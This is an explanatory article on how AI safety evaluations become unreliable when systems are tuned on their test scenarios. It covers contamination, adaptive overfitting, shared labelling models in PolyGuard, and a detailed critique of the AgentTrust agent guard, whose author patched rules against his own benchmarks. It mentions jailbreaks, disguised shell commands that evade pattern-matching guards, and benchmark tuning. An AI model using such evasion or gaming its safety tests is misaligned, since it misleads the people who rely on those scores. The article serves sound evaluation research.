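# Testing AI safety on scenarios the system was tuned on

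## How a safety evaluation comes to use familiar scenarios

Developers and regulators use safety evaluations to judge how an AI system will behave once people rely on it. Evaluators test the system on a sample of scenarios and report how many it handles correctly as a score. Each scenario pairs a prompt, a conversation or an AI agent's proposed action with the response or verdict that counts as correct. The system may be a large language model or a guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels prompts, replies or an agent's actions as safe or harmful.

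People run safety evaluations mainly to learn how a system will behave in scenarios they did not test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) therefore treats an evaluation as an inference from test results to conditions that the test did not include. The inference requires a sample that is large enough and resembles what the system will meet in use. It also requires that a pass reflect some general property of the system rather than its "having learned to pass". Familiar scenarios, which the system or its builders have already met in some form, undermine this last requirement, and the usual statistics do not detect this. Kaur calculates that if a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, its harm rate is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. The formula gives the same figure if the developers trained the model on all 520 prompts.

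### Training data, development set and held-out test

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant for household questions and wants a guard model in front of it. Its engineers collect 10,000 prompts and label each one safe or harmful. For example, they label a question about which cleaning products one should never mix as safe, and a request for a mixture that would make a flatmate ill as harmful. They use 8,000 of the prompts as training data, on which an algorithm adjusts the guard's parameters until its verdicts match the labels. Another 1,000 form the development set. The engineers run the guard on these, look at its mistakes and change the system in response, for instance by moving the threshold above which a prompt counts as harmful. The remaining 1,000 are the held-out test. The engineers don't use these until the guard is finished, so that neither the test's content nor its results can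 influence the guard.

Engineers tune a system whenever they change it in response to data, whether they retrain the model, edit a prompt, add a rule, move a threshold or pick one version over another. Repeatedly testing and changing a system is an optimisation loop, which is ordinary engineering but belongs on the development set. A test set is held out only if it has not influenced the system, whatever the file is called. Once the engineers alter the guard because of something they saw in the last 1,000 prompts, those prompts become part of the development set.

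Real detectors follow the same layout. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (hostile instructions placed in material the model reads). Its training split holds about 65,000 examples. The validation split, another name for a development set, holds more than 20,000 and is used only to choose the configuration and thresholds. The scores come from a test set of about 2,550.

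### How the test and the system become linked

The simplest link is contamination, where the training data contains test scenarios or close variants of them. It often happens by accident. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of the 450 items in a logic test shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The test and training data came from the same collection, which the script that checked for overlap had skipped because it was assumed to be used only for evaluation. Removing the shared items changed the scores of individual trained versions by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the training data of the open language model Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since fixed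 the error. Deleting duplicate text solves the problem when test and training data share whole items, provided someone checks every source.

Paraphrased test questions can get past a filter that searches training data for word sequences shared with the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, Llama 2 13B, on reworded questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Its accuracy rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent, about the same as GPT-4's, yet a search for shared word sequences found nothing. Translated questions also evade such a search. Spiesberger and colleagues collected pairs of training and test items that posed the same task in different words, then tested model developers' filters on them. The best single filter removed 6.5 percent.

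A filter that compared meanings would catch more overlap, but training can also raise scores on test items that have no counterpart in the training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over stories, accuracy on the other half rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles did not change, but the model scored near chance on it, so the comparison is weak. The effect also varies between benchmarks, since training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no gain. These benchmarks test ability rather than safety, but the mechanism, in which practice on half of a family of items helps with the other half, is not specific to reasoning.

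Safety tests contain many such families because authors often produce prompts from a template. The household engineers might insert the names of fifty poisons into one template that requests a crime novel scene where a character explains the method. A random split then puts some of the fifty prompts in the training set and others in the test set, and no two are identical. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public collection of attack prompts that all share one underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix, a string of characters that the attacker appends. Because the collection in effect contains only one case, the researchers built a replacement with 850 distinct requests.

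Prompts written from shared templates give a test less information than their number suggests, even before anyone trains on them. If *n* prompts fall into families of average size *m*, and results within a family have correlation ρ, Kaur puts the effective number of prompts at roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Checking for duplicate text does not correct this, and it can also miss closer links between training and test prompts. The training and test splits for *NeuroArmor* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, shared no rows, but 18 percent of the held-out prompts exactly matched an entry in the store of safe variants that it builds from training prompts.

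A whole dataset can act as one large template. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 public datasets to train classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal signals. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the classifiers had an AUC of 0.997, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, AUC fell to 0.912. This drop is a generalisation gap, the score on familiar scenarios minus the score on new ones. Eleven of the datasets are either wholly malicious or wholly benign, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from, for example by the layout of an office email. Fomin also found exact duplicates of benign prompts across datasets, and expects that deleting them would, if anything, widen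 the gap.

A system can be tuned to a test even if no test text enters its training data. Say the household guard lets through 12 of the 100 harmful prompts in its held-out test, a false negative rate of 12 percent. The engineers read the twelve, notice that most use the crime-novel frame and write a rule for it. The rule is based on particular test failures, but a duplicate check would miss the link because no text was copied. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) did something similar while building a guard model of the same name. They studied the errors of an early classifier, saw that it often mislabelled replies that complied with a request while adding caveats, and had GPT-4 write more training examples like them. This is good practice when the errors come from a development set, but using errors from the final test would make that test familiar to the system.

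A system can be tuned to a test even if nobody reads the scenarios, because a team may use the test scores to choose which version to release. If twenty versions of the guard all had a true accuracy of 90 percent and made independent errors, the luckiest would score close to 92 percent on a test of 1,000 prompts. A team that released that version and reported its score would overstate its accuracy by about two points. Versions of one system tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller, but repeated selection adds to it. Researchers call such gains adaptive overfitting when they come from repeated use of one test and do not carry over to new scenarios. Deleting duplicates between the training and test data does not help, because the test affects the system only through its scores. The remedy is to choose the version using a separate development set.

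Choices of this sort are common in published comparisons, and the bias does not always favour the method one would expect. *GuardNet* (2026) ranks detectors using the threshold at which each scores best on the test. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4, their strongest rival, and kept the one that performed best. For some of the language models, Fomin chose which layer the classifier reads by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, the condition under study. This inflates the score on those datasets, which is the lower of the two being compared, so if anything it understates the gap.

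Training and test can also share a definition of harm. When one team writes both the policy a guard must enforce and the labels used to score it, the team's assumptions shape both. If the household engineers consider all questions about medicine doses safe, their guard will learn to pass a question about a lethal dose, and their test will count that as correct. New prompts from the same team would repeat the mistake. The *WildGuard* team drew up its own list of 13 harm categories, generated synthetic training prompts from it, and took its 1,725 test pairs of prompt and reply from the same synthetic data. A kind of harm missing from the list would tend to be missing from both training and test. Three human annotators labelled each test item, which makes the labels less dependent on the team's assumptions, though the annotators agreed only moderately beyond chance on whether a prompt or reply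 was harmful. Outsiders with their own definition of harm could expose shared assumptions that a search for duplicates would miss.

### One labeller on both sides: PolyGuard

Language models increasingly write or label the examples, so a model's tendencies can enter both the training data and the test. Sometimes this contaminates the training data with test items. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8 percent of the coding benchmark HumanEval in a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated. Overlap in how the two sets were labelled is harder to detect than reworded test items.

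Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, built a guard model for 17 languages. They trained it on translations of WildGuard's training data, along with real conversations, and translated WildGuard's test data for the main test. Each item also needed a harm category. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed categories for the WildGuard items in both the training and test sets. When they disagreed, the team chose the category using WildGuard's existing safe-or-harmful labels and a third model, Llama-3.1-405B. All three models used Llama Guard 3's instructions, and the translations kept the labels of the English originals.

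The training and test prompts differ, but the same two models judged both. If both models class a fictional poisoning as a violent crime, PolyGuard learns to do so from the training data and is marked correct for it on the test. Deleting every duplicate prompt would not change this. Kumar and colleagues also tested on benchmarks they describe as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but GPT-4o again supplied the labels for two of these, XSafety and MultiJail.

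Llama Guard 3 is also one of the models compared with PolyGuard. PolyGuard beats it on most measures of the main test, but Llama Guard 3 is slightly better at naming the exact harm categories of a reply, scoring 87.2 percent against 86.7 percent for the best comparable version of PolyGuard trained on Qwen2.5. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to PolyGuard's tendency to name several categories at once. Llama Guard 3 may also have an advantage because it helped make the labels, and we can't distinguish between these explanations using the scores.

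The XSafety results offer slight evidence of such an effect. GPT-4o labelled that benchmark twice, once with Llama Guard's instructions and once with those of Aegis, another guard model. On the English prompts, Llama Guard 2 and 3 were the only two of eleven detectors to score higher under the Llama Guard labels, by about three points each. The pattern does not appear on the translated prompts, and on MultiJail the choice of instructions changes scores by less than a point, so the results support no firm conclusion. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling models may have passed on their biases. They used several models to reduce the risk, which helps where the models err differently but does not address errors they share.

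### Three questions that one score can answer

After the engineers add their crime-novel rule, the household guard catches all twelve prompts that it had missed. Reusing familiar scenarios is the right way to check whether known failures are fixed, because a test on new prompts could not show that the guard now catches these twelve.

Testing whether the guard handles new cases of the same kind requires prompts that the engineers have not seen, such as crime-novel requests from another author. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guard models did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. The result also depends on what counts as "the same kind". Fomin's figure of 0.997 is for new prompts from datasets used in training, while the 0.912 is for prompts from a dataset not used in training. A company choosing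 a guard probably cares more about the lower figure.

Even a properly held-out test may not settle whether a system is safe in use, because that depends on what people will send it. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based scale, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. A clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate under another unless someone can argue for a connection between them. Attackers also adapt to the guard they face, and Fomin warns that testing on left-out datasets does not measure this.

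How much familiarity matters depends partly on what a score is meant to show. The strictest view is that only a test that has had no influence on the system counts as evidence about cases nobody prepared it for. Others think tuning a system against known failures is a sound way to make it safer, as long as the developers disclose which scenarios they used. Still others consider unreliable labels the larger problem, because a wrong answer key distorts the score on new scenarios as much as on old ones.

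## A worked case: AgentTrust and its two benchmarks

In 2026, a single author released AgentTrust, a guard for AI agents, together with two benchmarks for testing it. Agents act through tool calls, such as deleting a file, running a shell command or sending data to a website. AgentTrust checks each call before it runs and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. The same person wrote the guard's rules, the test scenarios and the correct answers, so the test and the system are closely linked. But the author discloses more than many developers do, giving scores for old versions, naming the rules that exist only for the benchmark and admitting to patching the guard after seeing test results. The scenarios and correct answers are public too, and this openness makes it possible to examine the case.

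The guard works mainly by matching text. Each rule contains a pattern, a risk level from none to critical, and a verdict. For instance, one rule rates commands containing `chmod 777` as high risk and blocks them, because `chmod 777` lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. If several rules match, the most severe verdict applies. If nothing matches, the guard allows the call, so a dangerous command that the author did not foresee will usually get through.

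### Rules written with the test at hand

The internal benchmark has 300 scenarios, 50 in each of six categories such as file operations and credential exposure. The correct verdict is allow for 133 of them, warn for 38 and block for 129. The author used these scenarios to develop the rules, so the benchmark is a development set.

Version 0.2.0 had 22 rules and gave the right verdict in 44.3 percent of scenarios. A guard that allowed everything would have scored the same, since 133 of the 300 calls are harmless. The score rose to 94.0 percent with 68 rules and to 97.7 percent with 86. The author then added 84 more rules, and the score slipped to 97.0 percent, a difference of two scenarios. By then the benchmark had almost no room left to show improvement.

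We can't tell from these scores how much of the rise would carry over to new commands. The author also tested a list of 50 patterns for well-known dangerous commands, which scored 49.3 percent. The 68-rule version was not much longer and scored 94.0 percent. The short list got none of the warn scenarios right, which explains part of the gap, but a guard that missed only those scenarios would still score 87.3 percent. The rest of the gap could come from better general rules, from rules fitted to these 300 scenarios, or from both.

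Four rules are clearly fitted to the benchmark. They match invented web addresses that some scenarios use for attackers, such as evil.com, and would do little against a real attacker. The author keeps them in a separate file that the guard doesn't load in normal use. AgentTrust scores 97.0 percent with them and 95.0 percent without, and the author uses the lower figure as the headline result. This correction covers six scenarios. The other 170 rules stay in place, and the author doesn't report how many of them began as fixes for benchmark failures.

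The author also divides the 300 scenarios into 204 for development and 96 for testing, and states that no settings were tuned on the 96. These settings are thresholds for three optional parts of the system, which suggest safer commands, look for attacks spread over several calls, and store earlier judgements by a language model. None of these parts affects the headline score. Switching off the first two leaves accuracy unchanged, and the headline test doesn't use the language model. The rules produce the score, so if all 300 scenarios guided the rules, the split does very little to protect the score from tuning. The author presents the split mainly as a convenience for other researchers who want to train on the benchmark.

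### Testing again after patching

The second benchmark has 630 scenarios. It covers tools that the internal benchmark leaves out, including newer programming languages and package managers, and it contains many commands disguised to slip past pattern matching. The author wrote it after freezing the rules of version 0.4.0, so it was initially a held-out test of those rules. But whenever a scenario exposed a missing rule, the author added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The paper discloses this and does not claim that the resulting score measures performance on unseen cases.

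As with the household guard's crime-novel rule, testing again on the same scenarios can confirm that a patch works. It can also reveal errors the patch has caused elsewhere, such as blocked safe commands. For a pattern-matching guard, though, the confirmation is close to guaranteed, because the author can adjust the pattern until it matches. A rule written for one way of wiping a database may still miss another way that isn't in the benchmark.

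*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a stricter check within the repair cycle. Developers retrain the guard when a new kind of use defeats it. They deploy it only if it scores at least 95 on that kind of use, on a measure combining missed harms and false alarms, and loses no more than 5 points on held-out data for any earlier kind. AgentTrust has no held-out scenarios, since all 630 were open to patching.

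The paper does not report the score before the patches, which would be the most useful figure, or say how many rules the second benchmark prompted. The total number of rules does not show this, because the paper counts 170 in both version 0.4.0 and version 0.5.0, the one it tests. An outsider could run the released version 0.4.0 on the 630 scenarios, but the score would be too high if that release already contains some of the patches.

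Even the score after patching is uncertain. Verdict accuracy is 96.7 percent in the abstract and one table, but 95.4 percent in another table. On 630 scenarios, these correspond to 21 and 29 errors. The author attributes a similar gap on the internal benchmark to the four rules for invented addresses, but doesn't explain this one, and the instructions for reproducing the two tables name the same script. The two figures can't describe the same run, because the table with 95.4 percent also reports a false negative rate of 6.4 percent on 344 dangerous calls. That is 22 missed attacks, more than the 21 errors of all kinds that 96.7 percent implies. The breakdown by verdict given with the 96.7 percent figure averages about 95.3 percent, so the lower figure seems safer to quote.

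The author's component tests show that the second benchmark is still useful. AgentTrust's ShellNormalizer rewrites disguised commands in plain form before the system applies its rules. Switching it off makes no difference on the internal benchmark, which has few disguised commands. On the second benchmark, switching it off lowers accuracy from 95.4 to 90.3 percent and raises the false negative rate from 6.4 to 15.7 percent. Both runs used the same patched rules, so patching affects this comparison less than it affects the headline score. However, the author wrote both the disguises and the methods for undoing them, and real attackers may choose disguises that the methods don't cover.

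SessionTracker, the component that looks for attacks spread over several calls, made no difference on either benchmark. Every scenario is a single call, so neither benchmark could test it. The author acknowledges this gap and plans a benchmark of multi-step attacks.

### The comparison with an untuned model

The strongest rival in the paper is DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model that the author asked to judge each call from a short prompt with no examples. In the table below, a missed attack is a call that the system should have blocked but instead allowed or only warned about.

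| System | Benchmark | Verdict accuracy | Attacks missed | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 300 scenarios | 95.0% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 300 scenarios | 82.3% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 630 scenarios | 95.4% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 630 scenarios | 85.1% | 1.7% | 3.2% |

The author concludes that an untuned general model cannot match rules that encode knowledge of the field. But AgentTrust's rules had been revised against these same scenarios, while DeepSeek-V3 had no such preparation. AgentTrust leads by 65 scenarios on the second benchmark. If the patches fixed that many and broke none, the frozen version was no more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.

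A rule written after seeing the test scenarios can outscore capable models without being a good rule. Pochampally (2026) deliberately showed this in *DelegationBench*, using 156 scenarios about when an agent should act and when it should ask the user first. After looking at the scenarios, he wrote a three-line keyword rule that agreed with human annotators 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten language models tested. He also built 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one important respect, such as whether a deletion can be undone. The keyword rule changed its decision in only 9 of these pairs (18.8 percent), while the models changed theirs in 45.8 to 70.8 percent. AgentTrust's rules are far more detailed, and it also pairs dangerous commands with similar harmless ones to defeat simple keyword matching. But the paper doesn't report how often the guard judges both commands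 in a pair correctly, which would be a more demanding measure than overall accuracy.

The answer key also puts DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage. Its prompt offers "review" as a verdict, but review is never the correct answer in either benchmark. The prompt printed in the paper also doesn't explain which level of risk calls for a warning and which for a block. The error rates imply that DeepSeek-V3 got 53 of the 300 internal scenarios wrong, and that only 13 of these were missed attacks or safe calls flagged as risky. In the other 40, it either gave the wrong verdict on a call that should have received a warning or answered "review" to one that should have been blocked. Much of its deficit may therefore come from not being given the author's labeling conventions.

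DeepSeek-V3 missed fewer attacks than AgentTrust on both benchmarks, and missed attacks matter most for safety. The paper's text claims that AgentTrust leads on every measure of the second benchmark, but its table contradicts this. The author also tried combining the two by having the model review every call the rules don't block. This cut missed attacks on the second benchmark from 6.4 to 0.3 percent, but it raised the share of safe calls flagged from 2.1 to 4.8 percent and lowered overall accuracy to 90.5 percent. A company protecting important data might well prefer the combination despite its lower accuracy.

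### One person's labels

The author alone labelled the internal scenarios, following a written rubric. An action that can't be undone is at least high risk. The risk rises by a level each time the action reaches further, from the project's own files to the user's other files, the operating system or outside machines, and it rises again if the action involves passwords or keys. Calls with no risk or low risk are allowed, medium-risk calls get a warning, and high-risk or critical-risk calls are blocked. Others can use the rubric to check the labels. The author recommends a study in which others label a sample, and predicts a Cohen's kappa above 0.7 for verdicts and above 0.55 for risk levels, but reports no measured values.

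Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. If *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Two people who used the verdicts in the same proportions as the author would agree by chance on about 40 percent of the internal scenarios. A kappa of 0.7, the bottom of the predicted range, would then mean that a second person agreed with the author on about 82 percent. AgentTrust agrees with the author's labels on 95 percent, so in that case it would match the author better than a human following the same rubric does. This could easily happen if the rules reflected the author's own habits of judgement as well as the general principles.

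Agreement measured on similar tasks suggests that the prediction is plausible but far from assured. Two annotators in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) chose between allow, warn, review and refuse, nearly the same verdicts as AgentTrust's, and agreed on 85.5 percent of 27,819 initial labels. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.85 for kappa among experts who judged the safety of agents operating a phone. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports a multi-annotator kappa of 0.82 for harm labels on individual tool calls. But Pochampally's three annotators reached only 0.44 on a comparable measure when they chose between four responses. An agreement study on AgentTrust's scenarios could fall anywhere in this range.

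### Are the severity errors a matter of opinion?

AgentTrust does much worse at naming the exact risk level than at choosing a verdict. It matches the author's level in 75.7 percent of the internal scenarios with the four benchmark rules loaded, and in 73.7 percent without them. The author found that about 35 of the 73 mismatches with the rules loaded, almost half, lie between high and critical, a boundary the paper calls "subjective even for humans". These errors don't change what the guard does, since it blocks both kinds of call. But the paper supports that explanation with no disagreements between humans, only these disagreements between a set of rules and one person.

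Research on software security gives the claim some support. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 users of CVSS, a standard method for rating the severity of security flaws on a scale that also runs from none to critical. The users disagreed about several judgements that go into a rating. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68 percent gave at least one flaw a different severity. The researchers chose kinds of flaw that they expected to cause disagreement, so ratings of typical cases may be more stable. Still, the results show that a written standard doesn't ensure consistent ratings, even from one person.

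Ratings of agents' tool calls can be more consistent than this. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), human annotators scored the risk of tool calls on a four-point scale and gave the same score 91.5 percent of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance and would be easy to reach if most of the calls were plainly harmless, but it is evidence that people can agree on levels of risk. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) tolerated small differences. Three language models rated tools on five levels using criteria much like AgentTrust's, and a human reviewed only the cases where the ratings were two or more levels apart. Collecting three ratings per tool at least makes disagreement visible, which AgentTrust's single ratings do not.

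The paper's example suggests a different explanation for some of the 35 errors. The command `chmod -R 777 /var/www` gives every user of the machine full access to a website's files. The author labelled it critical, and AgentTrust rated it high. The guard's rule for `chmod 777` assigns high risk wherever the files are, while the rubric raises the risk when an action reaches beyond the project. A second person following the rubric could well agree with the author, in which case the rule is at fault. The author also claims that people who apply the rubric faithfully will produce the same labels, which is hard to reconcile with an inherently subjective boundary. Having two or three people label the 35 scenarios independently would do much to settle the question.

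Even if the claim is right, at least 29 of the 73 severity errors fall into none of the categories in the author's analysis. The analysis of wrong verdicts is also incomplete, covering only nine: three misspelled package names, four deeply disguised commands and two calls whose danger depends on context. Nine errors in 300 match the 97.0 percent configuration, but the headline figure of 95.0 percent implies 15. The other six are presumably calls that only the rules for invented addresses catch, and analysing them would show what the guard does when data goes to an address it doesn't recognise. The author also inspected only the scenarios where the guard and the label disagreed, so would have missed any wrong label that the rules had been tuned to reproduce.

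### What the author's safeguards achieve

The author recognises the risk of "self-refereeing", where one person builds both a system and its test, and describes three safeguards against it. One is to keep the four benchmark rules separate from the product. This lowers the headline score by two points, but the rest of the ruleset still reflects the scenarios that guided it.

Another safeguard is the second benchmark, which the author calls independent. It is independent in that it came after the rules were frozen and covers different tools. It exposed missing rules and showed what the ShellNormalizer contributes, which the internal benchmark could not have done. But the same author wrote it, so it can share the guard's blind spots, and it stopped being independent of the rules once they were patched in response to it. Reporting the first score before fixing anything would have preserved most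 of its value as a test with almost no extra work.

The third is the release of all scenarios, labels and test scripts, with an invitation to outsiders to dispute the labels or write their own scenarios. This allows other people to carry out the missing checks, such as a second set of labels or a run of the old rules on the new scenarios, though the paper reports no such check by anyone else. Publication doesn't make the scores more reliable by itself, and the author kept the result files for individual runs private.

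## The case for tests the developers have never used

AgentTrust discloses that its guard was patched in response to the second benchmark. On the strictest view of reused tests, this disclosure doesn't make the resulting score any more informative about new cases. The usual statistical argument from a test score to future performance requires the system to be independent of the test, and it no longer applies once test results have influenced the system, whatever the developers intended. A related argument is that developers who write their own test will probably overlook in it whatever they overlooked in the system.

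### What a score guarantees for a fixed system

Suppose the household engineers have finished their guard and want to know its true accuracy, the share of all future prompts that it would judge correctly. They take a random sample of *n* prompts, label them and count the correct verdicts. The score will be somewhat too high or too low by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often luck produces a large error. The chance that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). If the engineers will accept a chance of δ, they can solve for the number of prompts:

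*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) start from this formula to work out when developers need new test data. The engineers need 738 prompts for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence (ε and δ both 0.05). This holds however the guard works, as long as the prompts are independent of one another and the guard does not depend on which prompts ended up in the sample. The first run of AgentTrust's frozen rules on 630 new scenarios would have met the second condition. If the scenarios were also independent, its score would have been accurate to within 5.4 points, with the same confidence, for scenarios of the kind AgentTrust's author writes.

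Now suppose the engineers have built 100 versions of the guard before running the test, and want all 100 scores to be within 5 points of the truth. The chance that at least one score is further off is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. The engineers can therefore divide the risk they accept equally between the versions. With *T* versions, this means replacing δ with δ/*T*:

*n* ≥ ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²)

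For 100 versions, the formula gives 1,659 prompts. This is only a little more than twice as many as for one version, because the number of prompts grows with the logarithm of the number of versions. The guarantee covers all 100 scores at once, so it covers the version the engineers choose because it scored best.

Choosing the luckiest of twenty versions on 1,000 prompts overstated the guard's accuracy by about two points. The error grows with more versions and a smaller test. Suppose the engineers test 100 versions on 300 prompts, the size of AgentTrust's internal benchmark. Each version again has a true accuracy of 90 percent, and the versions make independent errors. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version should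 score about 94.3 percent (94.1 percent by an exact binomial calculation). The engineers would then report that their guard errs on about 6 prompts in 100, when its true error rate is 10 in 100.

This is the simplest form of adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without anyone cheating. When versions fail on the same prompts, their scores differ less by chance, so picking the best one inflates the result less. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that models trained on a shared benchmark often make very similar predictions. The paper also describes how common this kind of selection is. The team behind RoBERTa, a widely used language model from 2019, kept only the version that did best on the validation data and reported its score on the same data.

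### When each version depends on earlier results

The figure of 1,659 holds only if the engineers could have written down all 100 versions before seeing any results. In an optimisation loop they can't do this, because they use the first version's test results to decide what the second version should be. The second version then depends partly on the test prompts, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it. In an extreme case, if the engineers add a rule for every failure on a test of 738 prompts, the guard will eventually score 100 percent, whatever its true accuracy. Anyone who applied the formula for a fixed system would wrongly conclude that the guard is at least 95 percent accurate.

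One way to repair the argument is to count every version that the engineers might have built. Suppose they learn only whether each version passed or failed. The second version can then take two forms, depending on the first result, and the third can take four. Over 100 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible versions, although the engineers build only 100 of them. The guarantee has to cover all the possible versions, because which ones the engineers build depends partly on chance in the sample. Replacing *T* with this number raises the requirement from 1,659 prompts to about 14,600.

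Engineers learn far more from an exact score than from a pass or a fail, so they could produce many more possible versions in response. With exact scores, the same method of counting requires roughly 247,000 prompts. Using a fresh test for every version would take fewer prompts and restore the original guarantee, because no version has been run on its own test before. The total is *T* × ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²), or 165,900 prompts for 100 versions. At two minutes per label, one person would need about three years to label them. Stricter requirements increase the total. Hubis and colleagues calculate that fresh tests for just 10 models, accurate to within one point with 99 percent confidence, would take 380,000 examples. One shared test of 38,000 would be enough if developers had fixed all 10 models in advance.

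These calculations give the amount of data a guarantee requires. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses random data to show how wrong a score can be without one. The researchers generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 variables each and gave every point one of two labels at random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50 percent. Half of the points were training data and the other half were the holdout, or held-out test. A simulated analyst measured how each variable correlated with the label and kept those with large enough correlations in the same direction on both halves. Of these, the analyst took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and built a classifier that combined them by vote. It scored over 63 percent on the holdout.

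Each chosen variable had matched the holdout labels slightly more often than chance would predict, and the vote combined these 500 small chance advantages. With 10,000 holdout points, the score of one classifier fixed in advance would be accurate to within 1.4 points with 95 percent confidence. Even if the analyst counted all 10,000 variables as separate classifiers, the formula for fixed systems would allow an error of only 2.5 points, but the actual error was 13 points. Few safety teams examine a test this thoroughly, so the experiment is a poor guide to typical inflation. But it shows that counting looks, which works for fixed versions, can fail by a wide margin when later choices depend on earlier results.

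Keeping the prompts secret doesn't remove the problem. Organisers of machine learning competitions usually hide the test items and publish only scores on a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015) warn in *The Ladder* that participants who submit repeatedly may still overfit to the hidden data. To prevent this, organisers often round the scores or limit how often people can submit, but Blum and Hardt call these methods poorly understood.

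Safety evaluations may be more exposed to tuning than competitions, because they usually report several measures. One version of a guard may miss the fewest attacks while another raises the fewest false alarms, and a developer can learn something about the test from each result. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that, with many criteria, the necessary test size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, much faster than the logarithmic growth that applies to fixed systems. A common explanation for the reliability of leaderboards is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best score. This offers less protection when different systems can be best on different measures, so the reliability of single-score leaderboards may not carry over to safety tests.

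### When one team writes both the system and the test

A fresh test gives a guarantee only about the kind of prompt it contains. If the household engineers write the new prompts themselves, the score estimates how the guard will do on prompts they would think of. They mistakenly believe that all questions about medicine doses are safe, so their test will not include any as harmful requests. Suppose that a fifth of the harmful requests the guard will meet concern doses, and that it catches none of these but 95 percent of the others. Its true rate is 76 percent, but the engineers' test will show 95 percent. Writing 300,000 prompts instead of 300 would make them more certain of that figure without correcting it.

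Researchers in forensic psychiatry have looked for this kind of effect in violence risk assessment tools. Clinicians and courts use these tools, which combine facts such as age and criminal history into a risk rating, to judge how likely a patient or prisoner is to offend. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, asked whether the tools seem to predict better when their designers help to run the study. They gathered results for the nine most commonly used tools, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people, of whom 31 percent went on to offend. They left out the studies in which researchers had calibrated the tools, since those were likely to give inflated results, so the comparison is between designers and outsiders who were both testing a finished tool.

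Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 (95 percent confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) when a designer of the tool was among the study's authors, and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) in independent studies. If a tool flagged half of the people who won't offend, it would flag 86 percent of those who will with a ratio of 6.22, and about 75 percent with a ratio of 3.08.

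The finding is less secure than these intervals suggest, because only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for offence type and the participants' age and ethnicity, the estimated effect became slightly larger but less certain, and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The main analysis also counted people rated moderate risk as flagged. When the researchers grouped them with the low-risk people instead, they found no clear effect.

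Designers' better results may also have innocent explanations. Designers know their tool well and may train its users more carefully, in which case their results show what it can do when used well. They may also study people similar to those they built it for. Less innocently, they may leave disappointing results unpublished. Singh and colleagues found no link between the effect and the quality measures they could check, such as rater training, but many studies didn't report these. Of the three explanations, studying similar people is closest to the worry about shared blind spots. A hospital that adopts a tool without its designers' help still has reason to expect results closer to the independent figure, unless its patients closely resemble the people the tool was built for.

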